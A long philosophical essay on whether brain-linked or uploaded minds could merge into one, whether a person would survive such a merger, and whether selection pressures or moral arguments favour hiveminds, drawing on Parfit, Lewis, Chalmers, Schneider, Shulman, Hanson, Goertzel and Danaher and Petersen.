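Total traffic is clearly the wrong measure. If 340 million Americans each expressed ten bits per second, they would produce 3.4 billion bits per second, 17 times the estimate for the corpus callosum. Vinge seems to have been contrasting the traffic inside a self with the traffic outside it. By that standard the country is not a self, because each citizen's brain handles vastly more information than the citizen exchanges with anyone else. IIT turns a similar idea into a precise rule, although Φ measures integration, not bandwidth.

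Whether linked brains form one mind may depend on the direction of the signals, as well as on whether they come from inside or outside the brain. The cone cells of one eye can transmit more than the corpus callosum, but people don't merge with what they see. Under integrated information theory (IIT), a one-way link could never join two brains, however fast it was. If A sends signals to B and B sends nothing back, A works as it would alone, and the pair has a Φ of zero. Biased competition also requires signals in both directions, because each brain has to be able to influence what the other attends to.

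The delay between brains also matters, relative to the speed of thought. A signal in an optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world, which may be quick enough to affect a decision that takes half a second. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars. Two people on different planets could exchange a billion bits per second without either affecting what the other was thinking at that moment. They could share memories, but their attention would remain separate. If both of their minds ran thousands of times more slowly, the same delay might not matter.

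We also can't tell from bandwidth whether each side has learned to use the other's signals. People born without a corpus callosum often don't have the problems that surgery causes, probably because their brains developed other arrangements. BT's halves kept working together with a fraction of the usual fibres, but two strangers with ten times as many connections would at first receive mostly noise. Even a well-established link can do different things at different times. In animals that sleep with half the brain at a time, the fibres stay in place while one half sleeps.

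Bandwidth therefore limits how closely two minds could join, but it doesn't determine whether they have joined. A better test would measure how much, and how quickly, each brain can change what the other perceives, remembers and decides. Two brains could be closely joined in one of these respects and not in another. If the reports about Krista and Tatiana are accurate, they share much of their sense of touch but make decisions much more separately, so a single figure in bits per second couldn't describe how closely they are joined.

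## Would a person survive a merger?

Suppose a link does turn two minds into one. In Sotala and Valpola's example, Albert and Bob merge into "Albob", who remembers doing what each man did and may well feel like both. But it is unclear whether Albert and Bob have survived or have died and been replaced by a new person. The law would need an answer too, to decide whether forcing someone to merge would be equivalent to murder, a question Sotala and Valpola raise.

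Albob's feelings can't settle whether a person survives a merger. In *Personal Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1971) described "q-memory", which is like ordinary memory except that the person who remembers an experience need not be the person who had it. If Albob seems to remember getting married in Leeds, and the memory is accurate, then somebody got married there, but it wasn't necessarily Albob. He would feel equally sure of having been there whether Albert had survived or had only passed on his memories.

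### Why Albob cannot be both men

Two people can be alike without being the same person. If Albert and Bob both survive as Albob in the strict sense, then:

1. Albert is the same person as Albob.
2. Bob is the same person as Albob.
3. So Albert is the same person as Bob.

The conclusion is false, because Albert and Bob were two people before the merger and could have played chess against each other. So at least one of the first two claims must be false. Perhaps Albert lives on with some extra memories and Bob is gone. But if the two men contributed equally, nothing could make Albob one of them rather than the other, which leaves only the possibility that Albob is neither.

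On the philosopher David Lewis's view, both men can survive. *Survival and Identity*, a set of lecture notes, explains that he treats a person as a series of stages over time. Two people can share some stages, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Albert's and Bob's series are separate until the merger and coincide afterwards, so the two men are never identical, because their early stages differ. After the merger, there is one person if we count the stages present at that moment, and two if we count whole lives.

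Lewis's view has odd results when minds also divide. Suppose that Albob later splits into two people, each closely connected to both Albert and Bob. Albert and Bob can each be paired with either of the later two, which makes four complete series. Lewis counts each series as a person, so there were four people all along, although there were never more than two bodies. If five people merged and the result divided into four, there would be twenty people. The view is consistent, but it makes the number of people alive today depend on mergers and divisions that haven't happened yet.

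### What the main theories imply

According to psychological theories, a person lasts as long as there is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character. Sotala and Valpola note that on some versions, Albob is both Albert and Bob. Some of these versions require the original thought processes to continue, while others require only that Albob has both sets of memories. Supporters of either kind have to avoid the contradiction, perhaps by adopting Lewis's view.

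Other versions add a uniqueness condition, so that Albert can be the same person as Albob only if nobody else has an equal claim. Bob has an equal claim, so neither man survives. But this makes Albert's survival depend on someone else's history. If a computer program that had never been a person supplied exactly the memories and tastes that Bob supplies, Albert would have no rival and would survive, even though the resulting mind would be the same in every detail.

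The philosopher Eric Olson defends a bodily view, often called animalism, which holds that each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism stays alive, whatever happens to the mind. A cable between their brains would kill neither organism, so Albert and Bob would both survive, as two animals whose brains support one mind. If engineers instead copied both minds into a computer and destroyed the bodies, both men would die. This view avoids the contradiction, but Albert probably wants to know whether he will still have his own thoughts and plans, and he could learn very little about that from animalism.

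On the soul view, a person's identity depends on something separate from the brain and its contents. Albert therefore either survives the merger or doesn't, depending on whether his soul ends up in Albob. But nobody could find out which, because Albob would have the same memories and say the same things whether it had Albert's soul, Bob's soul, both or a new one.

| Theory | Brains linked, both bodies alive | Minds copied and merged in a computer, bodies destroyed |
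|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity alone | Both survive | Both survive |
| Psychological continuity with uniqueness | Neither survives | Neither survives |
| Animalism | Both survive | Neither survives |
| Soul view | Depends on the souls | Depends on the souls |

Philosophers disagree widely about what makes someone the same person over time. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological one and 12 per cent a "further fact", such as a soul. The survey also asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent thought the person would survive this, and 31 per cent thought they would die.

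### Parfit on what matters

These theories are all attempts to determine whether Albert still exists. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that people are wrong to care so much about this. His main argument concerns division, the opposite of fusion. People have survived losing half their brain, so Albert could presumably survive if surgeons moved half of his brain to a new body and destroyed the rest. Now suppose they move each half to a different body and both operations succeed. Albert can't be the same person as both of the people who wake up, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Yet his relation to each is the same as it would have been if the other half had been destroyed. The success of the second operation can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that Albert could have everything that matters in survival without being the same person as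 anyone who exists afterwards.

Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of these links. A woman of ninety may remember nothing from age ten but remember being fifty, when she could still remember being ten. She is continuous with the child but only weakly connected to her. Connectedness comes in degrees, unlike identity, which is all or nothing.

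Fusion would preserve some connections and break others. If Albert and Bob fused into Albob, he could keep every memory of both men but not every desire. If Albert wants to visit Venice and Bob wants to visit nearby Padua, Albob can do both. But suppose Albert loves Wagner and votes Socialist, while Bob hates Wagner and votes Conservative. Parfit assumed that opposed attitudes of equal strength would cancel out, leaving a "tone-deaf floating voter".

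Whether Albert should welcome fusion depends on how closely he is connected to Albob and on what he thinks of Albob's features. Parfit rejected the rule that having half the usual connections would be half as good as survival. If hypnosis cured Albert of laziness, a fear of flying and an addiction to nicotine, he would be less connected to his future self and probably glad of it. But if Wagner and socialism were the only things that gave his life meaning, becoming Albob might be "nearly as bad as death". In the 1971 paper, Parfit compared choosing a partner for fusion to choosing a husband or wife, and suggested that people might try a "trial fusion" first.

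Opposed convictions might not cancel out, because Albob would know both men's reasons for voting as they do and might find one set more convincing. A merger could also create new conflicts. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge to promote communism and then discover that one favours Lenin's version and the other Mao's.

The philosopher Grant Gillett objected that fusion is hard even to imagine. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, agreed that the case "raises many doubts" and said this was why he had given it "little more than a glance".

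His example also involves only two people. If Albert merged with 999 others on equal terms, the resulting mind might still remember everything he had done, but his wishes would have about a thousandth of the influence over what it did next. Memories could therefore survive a large merger much better than wishes. Danaher and Petersen compare dissolving into a hivemind to the death of the self, although they add that parts of the person, including some sentience, would continue within it.

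### Merging slowly

If brains have to learn to use each other's signals, a real merger would probably take months or years. Chalmers gives an argument that gradual change is safer than sudden change. Suppose that surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old cells did. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. Dave seems to be the same person from each month to the next, so he should be the same person at the end. Anyone who thinks one of these steps killed him must then consider smaller and smaller steps, and eventually has to say that replacing a single neuron can kill.

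If Dave is awake throughout, his consciousness also continues in a single stream. Chalmers considers this an extremely strong reason to say that Dave survives. One could reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave is slowly dying. Chalmers doubts this because our brains replace their matter over the years anyway, and few people think this is killing them.

The same reasoning fails for Albert and Bob. Suppose engineers join their brains one connection at a time over ten years, while both men stay awake. If no small step ends a person's existence, then Albert and Bob are both identical to Albob, which is the same contradiction as before. An unbroken stream of consciousness cannot guarantee survival either, because two streams would merge into one. Either at least one small step ends somebody's existence, or for some period it is indeterminate how many people there are.

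Chalmers could reply that Dave's case is different because nobody else is becoming the same person. That is fair, but it relies on something like the uniqueness condition. The cases also differ because Dave's new parts do the same work as the old ones, so he keeps his own memories and character, while Albert becomes a mind that is half Bob no matter how slowly he merges.

Parfit would accept that, partway through a merger, there may be no answer to whether the person survives. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a range of operations that replace more and more of someone's cells and psychological features with those of another person. He thinks that in the middle of the range, whether the original person survives is an "empty question". Similarly, when a political party splits into two rivals, we can know everything that happened without deciding whether the old party still exists. Parfit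 admitted that this is very hard to believe about oneself. He compared his remaining doubts to the fear he felt at the top of a skyscraper, even though he knew he was in no danger.

### Merging with an AI

If Albert merges with an AI that has never been a person, there is no Bob, so the contradiction disappears and the uniqueness condition is met. Albert could then be the resulting person, unless the merger changes him too much. The AI might still have strong tendencies from its training, which could override Albert's wishes just as Bob's would.

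The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who merge with AI to improve themselves might cease to exist. She mainly criticizes "patternism", the view that a person is a pattern of information processing and not the matter that carries it out. Many supporters of radical enhancement hold some version of this view. Schneider points out that enhancement is meant to change the pattern. If a person is that pattern, a large enough change would replace them with someone else, and patternists haven't said how much change a person can survive.

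A pattern can also be copied. If a computer ran Albert's pattern while he sat beside it, he and the program would have the same pattern but could not both be Albert. So being Albert takes more than having the right pattern. Chalmers discusses a similar argument. If Dave's digital copy is not Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into him. Chalmers thinks the best reply is to treat copying as a kind of division, in which Dave survives as both without being identical to both.

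Schneider's first argument is harder to answer. A patternist could say that Albert's pattern may change as long as each stage overlaps enough with the one before. Chalmers thinks that people could survive a complete redesign of how their minds work if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity throughout. Growing up is a partial precedent, since adults think differently from toddlers. But Parfit's range of operations suggests that small enough steps could turn any mind into any other, so continuity alone doesn't guarantee that anything Albert values about himself would last.

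Schneider also questions the assumption that artificial parts would support consciousness. If they didn't, someone who replaced enough of their brain would no longer exist to enjoy the improvement. Chalmers finds it implausible that consciousness would fade as exact substitutes replaced neurons, because people would then insist that nothing had changed while being badly wrong about their own experience. But his argument covers only parts that behave exactly like the ones they replace. Enhancements are supposed to behave differently, so the argument gives more support to repairing a brain than to improving one.

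Schneider's arguments are good reasons to be cautious about radical changes, but much weaker reasons to avoid modest additions. An implant that helped Albert remember names would probably change him less than ten years of ordinary life would.

### Merging and then separating

Suppose that Albert and Bob merge into Albob for an afternoon, and that each then leaves with his own brain and nearly all of his old memories and character. Most people would say that Albert had come back. But the uniqueness condition implies that the man who leaves in Albert's body is neither Albert nor Bob, because through Albob he is psychologically continuous with both of them as they were that morning. Connectedness gives a better answer, because this man has most of Albert's memories and plans and few of Bob's.

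Parfit's 1971 paper describes a man who, near the end of a maths exam, divides his mind so that each half can try a different method, and then reunites it. Afterwards he remembers working through both calculations, each time without being aware of the other. Parfit thought we should treat him as one person throughout, partly because he has one body and partly because the division is brief. If the halves had lived apart for years, it would be much harder to call them one person.

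If Albob's memories were instead divided at random, as Vinge's remarks about copying and merging pieces of ego seem to allow, perhaps none of the resulting people would be Albert. Parfit also imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Each lives for only half a year, so the word "I" would cover too short a time to be of much use to them, and they would have to talk about past and future selves.

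If people fused in pairs once a year, their family trees would soon overlap. Each fusion could at most double the number of earlier people with whom someone is continuous, so in a population of eight billion, it would take at least 33 years for anyone to be continuous with everyone alive at the start (2³³ is about 8.6 billion). That person would have almost no direct connection to most of them.

### A mind that outgrows its origin

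Vinge thought an immortal mind would have to keep growing and might eventually feel little for the person it had once been. Parfit described something similar in beings whose bodies last for ever but whose direct psychological connections last only a limited time, such as 500 years. If one of them says, "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", listeners can't assume that the speaker remembers it or still has anything in common with the explorer. Parfit suggested that they should say an earlier self did it.

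The mind Vinge imagines differs in that it might still contain everything in the original. If Albert grew this way, he could remember his whole early life yet no longer care about anything he had cared about then. Parfit thought that most people want not only continuity but also to keep loving the people they love now and pursuing their present aims. But he accepted that people welcome some changes. A mind that had grown for a thousand years might be no more troubled by what it had lost than an adult is by no longer playing with toys.

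If Albert grows, no one else has a rival claim to be him, so he could remain the same person forever while losing most of what he now values. By contrast, if he merges with someone very like himself, he may keep most of what he values but not remain the same person.

### One body, one agent

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as unified, even if Parfit is right that no deep fact unifies them. If the two halves of someone's brain disagreed and sent conflicting orders to the limbs, neither half would achieve anything until they agreed, because they have "only one body with which to act". People who deliberate also have to see themselves as choosing between their desires, not just waiting to see which is strongest. Since careers and friendships take years, people have to treat their future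 selves as the same agent.

By this argument, it matters how many bodies Albob has. With one body, Albob would have to decide whether to go to Venice or stay at home, but with two, one body could go while the other stayed, so there would be less need to agree. But the Hogan twins seem to make many decisions separately, which suggests that even joined bodies don't always force people to become a single agent. The twins have to agree on where to walk, but two people can do that by bargaining.

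The philosopher Tim Christie appeals to biology instead. According to Danaher and Petersen, he argues that each human is a separate living organism, unlike a bee in a hive, and that this separateness shapes our moral practices. He thinks the morality of a collective species would be so different from ours that it is hard to imagine.

Danaher and Petersen answer that both arguments depend on present technology, as Korsgaard and Christie accept. If engineers could merge bodies, or remove the practical need for each body to decide for itself, the arguments would no longer apply. They also note that some people already seem less attached to individuality. The philosopher Galen Strawson, for example, describes himself as a succession of short-lived selves.

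The answer about technology works better against Christie, because a close enough link could change the biological separateness he relies on. Even then, people would need time to replace practices such as promising and punishment, which they built for separate individuals. Strawson's example is weak evidence against Korsgaard, because however he experiences his life, he still has one body and has to decide what to do with it.

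Korsgaard's argument is based on the need to act, so she considers possible changes in technology "neither here nor there". She says that the human body is the basic kind of agent only "as things stand". Albob, the merger of Albert and Bob, would also need to act, and would have to settle conflicts between the wishes it inherited from each of them. Technology could therefore make agents larger without removing their need for unity. Danaher and Petersen can accept this, since they suggest that a hivemind might be a larger individual.

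None of this guarantees that Albert would survive. Korsgaard thinks that people make themselves into continuing agents partly by choosing which plans and principles to treat as their own. If she is right, the degree to which Albert survived would depend partly on whether Albob adopted his plans. Albob would make that choice after the merger, when Albert could no longer object.

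## Would people merge, and would it be good if they did?

Many people would refuse to merge even if it were safe, because they think it would end their existence or because they like being separate. But if merged minds can do more work and make more copies of themselves, a small group of willing minds could eventually outnumber everyone else. Some philosophers think that outcome could be good.

### How the willing could outnumber the rest

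In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines an economy in which uploads can do nearly any job and firms can copy them cheaply. He expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Self-sacrifice gives a group an advantage because it lets the group copy and delete its members freely. People work much better at some times than at others. A group could save an upload at its sharpest, make a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep those that learned best, and delete the rest. An upload that wanted to keep living would object to both practices. Frequent deletion would also keep the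 group loyal, since a copy that exists for only a day has little time to develop its own aims.

The market would then spread the trait. As long as an upload could earn more than the rent on its computer, people would make more copies, which would push wages down to the level of the rent. Uploads that were even slightly less productive could then no longer afford to keep running.

A superorganism is a group agent and not a merged mind, because its members are still separate minds. Sotala and Valpola extend the argument to merged minds, which could use each other's knowledge and couldn't betray each other or leave one to do all the work. Even minds with different goals might merge as a kind of alliance. A mind that wanted to protect Finland's economy could join one that wanted to protect Sweden's, and the merged mind would try to do both. Merging would be easiest for minds that didn't care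 about preserving their identity. Sotala and Valpola compare such minds to bacteria, which pick up useful genes from one another and have no fixed genetic identity to protect.

Earning power has little effect on how many children people have today, and a top lawyer may have none. But an upload could spend its earnings on copies of itself. Sotala and Valpola suggest that employers might all copy the best worker in a field, even if that worker was only 0.1% better than the next best.

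A modest advantage could be enough to spread the willingness to merge. Suppose that willing minds start with 1 per cent of all computing power, and that in each round of growth their holdings rise by 10 per cent relative to everyone else's. After n rounds:

willing minds' holdings ÷ everyone else's = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.1ⁿ

Even if nobody changed their mind about merging, those willing to merge would hold more than half of the computing power after 49 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 97. Ninety-seven rounds would take about 2,400 years if each lasted a human generation of 25 years, but less than two years if each lasted a week.

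### What the forecast depends on

The forecast depends most on uploading. People with brain implants can't copy themselves, so higher earnings wouldn't give them more descendants. The forecast also assumes that merged minds are more productive and that the law lets uploads multiply as fast as they can afford to. A safer assumption is that copies would be as willing to merge as their originals, at least at first.

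Sotala and Valpola describe several obstacles to merging. Two minds may have incompatible values, or may wrongly believe that they agree. Someone who has promised to keep other people's secrets may feel unable to open their memory to anyone. The merge might fail and leave a mind that is no longer sane. An enemy could build a mind with false information or hidden flaws and send it to join a rival group.

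Selection might reduce some of these obstacles. Uploads that didn't mind deletion could test many ways of merging and keep whatever worked, and a person who valued their identity could stay as they were and let a copy merge. Sabotage is harder to overcome. The more a merged mind knows, the more an enemy gains by getting inside it, so sensible minds would be slow to merge with strangers.

Robin Hanson, who had written about an economy of uploads in the 1990s, thought Shulman underestimated the drawbacks of keeping values the same. In his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that teams and firms share values much more closely than nations do. Copies that worked in different jobs would learn different things, and there might be no easy way to combine that knowledge in one mind. A group that kept returning to the same saved copy would prevent its values from drifting but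 lose much of what its members had learned. Hanson also argues that contracts and property already provide most of the gains from cooperation. An upload could agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay its way. He concludes that organisations of uploads might be somewhat larger than today's, but he does not conclude that one would take over the world.

This is a good argument against a single world-sized mind. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to preserve individual identity, because Hanson accepts that there would be some selection for uploads who take such terms calmly. He and Shulman disagree mainly about how strong that selection would be.

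Progress in AI raises a more basic doubt about whether firms will want uploaded workers at all. In late 2026, AI can do a good deal of skilled work, and nobody can upload a person. If AI continues to do legal work more cheaply than an uploaded lawyer could, few firms will pay for copies of the lawyer, merged or not. Shulman, in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), applied the same reasoning to intelligent programs in general. That version doesn't depend on uploading, but it is a prediction about software and gives little evidence about whether people will merge.

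### Mindplexes

People might also join something larger than themselves without uploading. In *Mindplexes*, the AI researcher Goertzel introduced the word "mindplex" for a system of intelligent systems that exchange a lot of information while each keeps its own consciousness and control over its actions. In the magazine Mindplex, he gives the example of a group of best friends in 2050 who share every thought and feeling through brain chips. The group would be more unified than a society but less so than one human mind.

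Goertzel, in *Is a Human Borg-Mind Inevitable?*, argues that such groups will probably push individuals aside. (The Borg are a species in *Star Trek* that absorbs people into a single collective.) He reasons that companies tend to grow as long as dealing with colleagues is easier than dealing with outsiders. He thinks organisations based on money dominate today because hiring someone is much quicker than finding a person who shares one's goals. If BCIs let people grasp each other's goals and feelings directly, groups based on understanding could form just as quickly. Goertzel expects these groups to work so well that companies will die out.

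But easier communication doesn't always produce larger groups. Goertzel himself notes that when firms can deal with one another cheaply, they tend to get smaller. If brain links let any two people understand each other within minutes, they could cooperate on a project without forming a permanent group.

Goertzel predicts that people will form many close-knit groups that sometimes merge or exchange members, rather than one mind, partly because he thinks a single mind would be worse at solving problems. Computer programs that search for solutions by imitating evolution often find better ones if several populations of candidate solutions develop separately before the programs compare them.

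His forecast also depends on which technology comes first. If advanced AI arrives before advanced BCIs, he thinks people who want greater powers will fuse with the AI, and only those who value humanity but not individuality will form mindplexes. Advanced AI now looks likely to arrive first, because AI has improved much faster than devices that write information into the brain.

### Altman's merge and its critics

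In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman of OpenAI called joining with machines "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better for humans and AI to form one team. Otherwise, people might turn out to be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then stops running.

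Altman's merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. Such a friendship isn't a merger in any sense that would threaten a person's identity. Investors are now funding something closer to the electrodes. Merge Labs launched with $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain-computer interfaces mostly as an easier way for people to interact with AI, which is a much smaller ambition than combining two species.

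People who join a team with an AI won't necessarily have any influence over what the team does. Goertzel thinks that if people fused completely with an AI much more powerful than themselves, the human part would become relatively insignificant. Fusion would then avoid a conflict between people and the AI only because the human part had almost disappeared.

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would own the computers that uploaded minds ran on, and who would be allowed to join. Torres is sure that technology billionaires would keep everyone else out. Torres also argues that uploads could share memories and personality traits so easily that they would blend into one "digital hive mind". In Torres's view, they would differ from us enough to count as a new species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the outcome Altman hopes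 for would mean the end of humanity.

Ownership is a serious question whatever billionaires intend, since an upload's existence would depend on whoever controlled the computer. The prediction of a single hive mind is weaker. Being able to share a memory doesn't make anyone want to merge, so Torres needs something like the selection argument to explain why people would. And if only a few rich people could upload themselves, everyone else would remain biological individuals.

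### An argument from moral change

Danaher and Petersen defend the hivemind in its narrow form, in which individuals dissolve into the whole. They claim only that it is one of several good ways to live. They first argue that people should be willing to consider other ways of living and even to experiment with them. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have supported slavery and thought that women should have fewer legal rights than men. Since moral views have changed so much, some of ours may be wrong too, including the belief that individuals matter most. That belief became central to European morality only over several centuries, and many Buddhists deny that there is a self at all.

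The history supports some humility, but it doesn't support merging minds. The end of slavery and the growth of women's rights both gave more people standing as individuals, so the trend suggests that individuals will matter more in future. The Buddhist example is better because it shows that a moral tradition can last for many centuries without putting the self at its centre, although Buddhists who reject the self have done so without access to anyone else's thoughts.

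Danaher and Petersen accept that openness needs limits, and propose judging hiveminds by values that most people already hold, such as intimacy and impartiality. Sven Nyholm took the sceptical side in a 2021 exchange with Danaher. He cited the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that we can understand each of our values only in light of the others. If Dworkin was right, it may be impossible to remove individuality without changing intimacy.

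The exchange also touched on what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, which people can't properly evaluate until they have had it. Having a first child is a standard example. If merging is like this, an experiment would be informative, but it would already have changed the person who had to judge the result.

### Intimacy

Danaher and Petersen claim intimacy as the first good of hiveminds. Friends and lovers try to get past each other's outward appearance, but their minds remain separate even during sex. People who shared experiences directly could remove that barrier.

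One objection is that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that members of a looser hivemind could keep some sense of being separate. They also doubt that separateness is essential, because people seeking intimacy try to break down the boundaries between them, and a complete merger would be the logical end of that effort.

The first reply is convincing, but it defends only links that leave both people in existence. The second is wrong about what lovers want. Someone who longs to be understood wants another person to understand them. Albob might know everything about Albert's childhood, but only as anyone knows their own past, and nobody thinks that remembering your own life makes you intimate with yourself. Someone trying to get closer to a friend may want fewer barriers between them without wanting to remove them all.

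Even a partial link could damage intimacy if it was unequal. *When Two Become One* (2024) lists psychological domination among the possible harms of linking brains. Danaher and Petersen themselves cite Aristotle's ideal of friendship, in which friends treat each other almost as equals. If one person's wishes gave way whenever their partner felt strongly, their partner would know them very well, but the two would not have that kind of friendship.

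### Solving problems and disagreeing

Hiveminds might also solve problems that separate people can't. Danaher and Petersen point out that an untrained human alone in the wild would die sooner than a chimpanzee, because people depend on tools and techniques that others have worked out. Research now needs large teams, and some scientific papers are so complex that no single author understands the whole paper. Danaher and Petersen conclude that people will need more and more rational unity to keep making discoveries.

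However, all of Danaher and Petersen's examples involve people who haven't merged. Scientists already combine their knowledge by dividing the work and publishing the results, and the best groups in the experiments by Woolley and colleagues were those whose members took turns speaking. Danaher and Petersen also argue that finding a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it. That is true, but it is a reason to use whichever method finds cures fastest. In 2026 the most promising method is probably AI, which doesn't require anyone to give up being an individual.

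It may also be unclear who has achieved anything. Most philosophical accounts of acting together say that each participant must intend to act as part of the group. Lyreskog and colleagues point out that the monkeys who jointly moved a virtual arm with their brain signals didn't know the others existed. In a network of thousands of people whose signals pass through an algorithm, perhaps nobody would recognise the final decision as theirs or understand why the network made it. Lyreskog and colleagues think our ideas of agency and responsibility don't yet fit such networks, so it is too early to say who would deserve credit or blame. They don't conclude that the networks would be bad, but the uncertainty about credit is awkward for anyone who thinks achievement makes a life go better, because that view requires someone to have achieved something.

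Merging would also reduce disagreement, and disagreement helps groups find their mistakes. Suppose five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote among them will be right about 84 per cent of the time. Five identical copies of one of these people, with the same evidence, will all give the same answer, so their vote will be right only 70 per cent of the time.

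A newly merged mind would do better than the copies, since it would start with everything the five people knew and could weigh it together. It might also do better than the vote on some questions. But it could gain from their different backgrounds only once, because after years of shared experience its parts would tend to hold the same beliefs for the same reasons. It would then have to get independent opinions from outside itself.

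John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people need to hear opponents who believe their own arguments, because an opinion that nobody challenges becomes a "dead dogma". A merged mind could remember the arguments on both sides of a question, but it would have more trouble keeping someone who still believed the losing side and went on looking for evidence. Sotala and Valpola's design with several streams of attention might help if the streams could reach different conclusions, but they all share the same memory.

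### Impartiality and the separateness of persons

Danaher and Petersen argue that seeing ourselves as separate makes us selfish. Parfit wrote that when he stopped believing in a deep fact about personal identity, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared", and he felt closer to other people. A hivemind would go further and remove the distinction between self and other. Danaher and Petersen call this a perfected form of impartial altruism.

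But Parfit changed his outlook by thinking about philosophy, so people may be able to get this benefit without merging. It is also doubtful that a hivemind would be altruistic. If its members helped each other, that would be like a man protecting his left hand with his right, which isn't generosity. And a hivemind could be as selfish towards outsiders as any person or nation. Lyreskog and colleagues say it isn't clear how joining minds would make anyone more impartial, and the merger to protect Finland and Sweden would be partial by design. Danaher and Petersen concede that individualism also supports virtues such as courage, care and responsibility.

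Liberal philosophers have a further reason to value the boundaries between people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls observed that one person can sensibly accept pain now for a greater benefit later. He accused utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total welfare, of treating a whole society as if it were one person. But when a society makes one person suffer to benefit another, the person who suffers gets nothing in return. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no larger social being that gains from such a sacrifice, only different people with their own lives.

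A completely merged mind would be the kind of being that Nozick said did not exist. If it accepted pain in one of its bodies to save another, the same mind would both suffer and benefit, so Rawls's complaint wouldn't apply. The danger lies in partial mergers such as a mindplex, whose members would still have experiences of their own. A group that thought of them as mere parts might sacrifice one as casually as a person gives up an evening to study. If no sharp line separates loose hiveminds from complete ones, there may be no clear point at which such a sacrifice stops being unjust, and it would be safer to assume that every member still counts.

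### Meaning

The last good on the list is a meaningful life. Some philosophers think meaning comes from satisfaction, others that it comes from doing something valuable, such as discovering a truth, and others that it requires both. Danaher and Petersen argue that a collective mind could meet any of these conditions. They also draw on another of Nozick's ideas, that people find meaning by going beyond their own limits and becoming part of something larger. Joining a hivemind would be an extreme way to do that. It might also offer a much longer life, as companies often outlive their founders.

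A hivemind could well have a meaningful existence, but Albert wants to know whether *his* life would be meaningful if he joined. If he dissolved into it, nobody would be left for whom being part of something larger was an achievement. The promise of a longer life has the same flaw, because the hivemind's survival wouldn't keep Albert alive any more than a company's survival keeps its founder alive. A mindplex would fit Nozick's idea better, because its members would still exist to value what they belonged to.

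### The collectivist regimes of the past

Communist governments in the twentieth century put the group before the individual, and millions of people died. Some readers will see this as a test of merging. Danaher and Petersen reply that communists wanted to end capitalism and make people freer and more equal, not to create a group mind, and that this aim is in many ways individualist. They attribute much of the cruelty to the belief that a perfect society would justify any sacrifice. They present the hivemind as only one good possibility and oppose forcing it on anyone.

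They add that these regimes may have failed because, without the right technology, people couldn't ignore their separateness, and that better links might remove this problem. The first reply is fair, but this one is alarming. Separateness was a problem for those regimes partly because people kept noticing that the official story was false, and some said so or refused to obey. A technology that stopped them from noticing would have made the regimes more stable without making them better.

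Shulman describes how a government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal upload, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its views had time to change. There could be enough copies to assign one to every other resident. Shulman notes that such a force could defend a liberal constitution just as reliably as a permanent tyranny. But if its founders had made a mistake, probably nobody inside it would object.

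A group like this might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies, so the loss might seem little worse than the deletions it routinely carries out.

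### Merging to keep up

Danaher and Petersen imagine a collective that comes to Earth and politely offers each person the choice of joining. In reality, people might face more pressure to join. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) quotes Elon Musk as saying that people could avoid becoming obsolete through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". Someone who merges for that reason may only want to keep a job, rather than to find intimacy or meaning.

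Competition could lead everyone to merge even if nobody liked the result. In this invented example, the numbers show how well a worker's life goes by the worker's own standards:

| | Other workers stay separate | Other workers merge |
|---|---|---|
| The worker stays separate | 10 | 4 |
| The worker merges | 12 | 7 |

The worker is better off merging whatever the others do. If all the workers reason this way, they all merge and each gets 7, although each would have had 10 if they had all stayed separate. Nobody forces them to merge, but none of them would have chosen this outcome for the group.

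An outcome can be good even if people are pressured into it. Many people learn to read partly because it is hard to earn a living otherwise, and few of them regret it. If life in a merged mind were worth 13 to each worker, competition would only have led them to a good outcome sooner.

We would have difficulty telling which case we were in. People who learn to read can compare their lives before and after, and they still care about most of the same things. A merged mind might be content because merging had changed what it wanted. Selection would make its contentment even weaker evidence that merging is good, since the minds that hated the idea would have become a shrinking minority or been unable to pay for their computers. If the selection argument is right, we should expect a world full of happily merged minds whether or not merging is good for anyone who does it.

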